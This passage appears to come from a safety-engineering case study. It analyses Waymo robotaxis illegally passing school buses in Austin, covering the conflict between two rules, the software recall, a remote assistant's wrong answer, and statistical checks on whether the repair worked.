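| Two | About one every 38 weeks | Just over two weeks |
| Three | About one every 460 weeks | About five weeks |

For a danger to children, two seems the better choice, since the company loses only some rides to a false alarm. The company has to choose the number before it sees the data, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain each violation away.

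### Whether to restrict the service

Austin's schools asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had done so, and it had not. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo thought the new software was sufficient and already better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment".

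Waymo's position has some merit. If its cars really were safer than human drivers near school buses, replacing their trips with taxi rides could have put more children at risk. But the company was relying on an update it had only just installed, and a pause of a few hours each school day would have given it time to check whether the update worked.

Waymo restricted its service in response to later faults. In 2026 it found that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA also reports that Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and changed its maps while it worked on a permanent repair. After cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways, Waymo restricted freeway driving. Both measures narrow the operational design domain (ODD) until the specification is adequate for the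 full domain again. For school buses, the equivalent would have been to exclude certain hours from the ODD.

### The conflict between two rules

A conflict between two reasonable rules caused the recall. One required the car to stay stopped for a school bus with its signals on, and the other barred it from holding up priority vehicles, which included public buses and school buses. In some cases a waiting car classified itself as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

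The rule about priority vehicles existed before the August release but had not caused this problem. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' actions, and the software then began to classify its own car as being in the way. This is a feature interaction, like the case of the pedestrian and the ambulance, and an update to a different component exposed it.

The main fault was a specification insufficiency, because the software put clearing the way above staying stopped. The requirement to stay stopped for a school bus that is letting children off should apply even when the car really is in the way. Waymo's repair supports this reading, because the new software no longer uses that order of priority. One could also call the wrong prediction a performance insufficiency, since a bus that is letting children off is usually not about to move, and the car was probably not holding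 it up.

Few human drivers would need to be told which rule takes priority, but Waymo had to write it down. Reviewing every rule that mentions buses might have revealed the conflict before any car encountered it.

### Checking that the repair worked

On 2 December Waymo's safety board decided to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The district had counted 19 violations in Austin alone, so some of those may have had another cause. Blad reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of these happened before August, the August release cannot have caused them.

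The failure-free calculation also works for violations. At 1.5 a week, the chance of two school weeks without any is e⁻³, or about 5%, so two clean weeks would have been fair evidence of an improvement. Austin did not get two clean weeks, and its letter reported five violations after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of these cars may not have received the update yet. By the middle of January the total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is five more in perhaps five weeks of school. The old rate would have produced seven or eight, so the difference could easily be chance.

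One of the new violations had a different cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistant. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms. Its software queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus, so human behaviour is not a high standard to beat here.

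The November repair could not have prevented this, because it changed the order of two rules and the January car was following a remote assistant's advice. The specification depended on that advice being right. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If they ask for help with 500 of them and assistants are wrong 1% of the time, assistants will tell five cars a week to go when they should wait. It would be safer to require the car to wait until its own cameras show that the stop arm has folded back, or until two assistants agree that it can go. Some cars would then wait too long behind a bus whose stop arm they cannot see.

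All three sources of difficulty appear in the case:

| What went wrong | Source | Specification or performance |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the way came before staying stopped | Delegated decision | Specification |
| New prediction software brought the two rules into conflict | Interaction between components | Specification, exposed by a change |
| The car could not tell whether the signals were active | Probably the open environment | Performance |
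| One wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus | Interaction with an operator | The assistant's performance, and a specification that relied on it |

The third row is the least certain. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Waymo's cars had trouble with the variety of signals on real buses.

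The official investigations remain open. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause and has added an incident from 25 March 2026 to its inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. NHTSA has opened a separate inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair.

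Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If the police cite every car the bus cameras catch, this is good evidence of improvement, because at the earlier rate even a month of school without a violation would be very unlikely by chance. Only weeks when school was in session and someone checked the recordings count as evidence.
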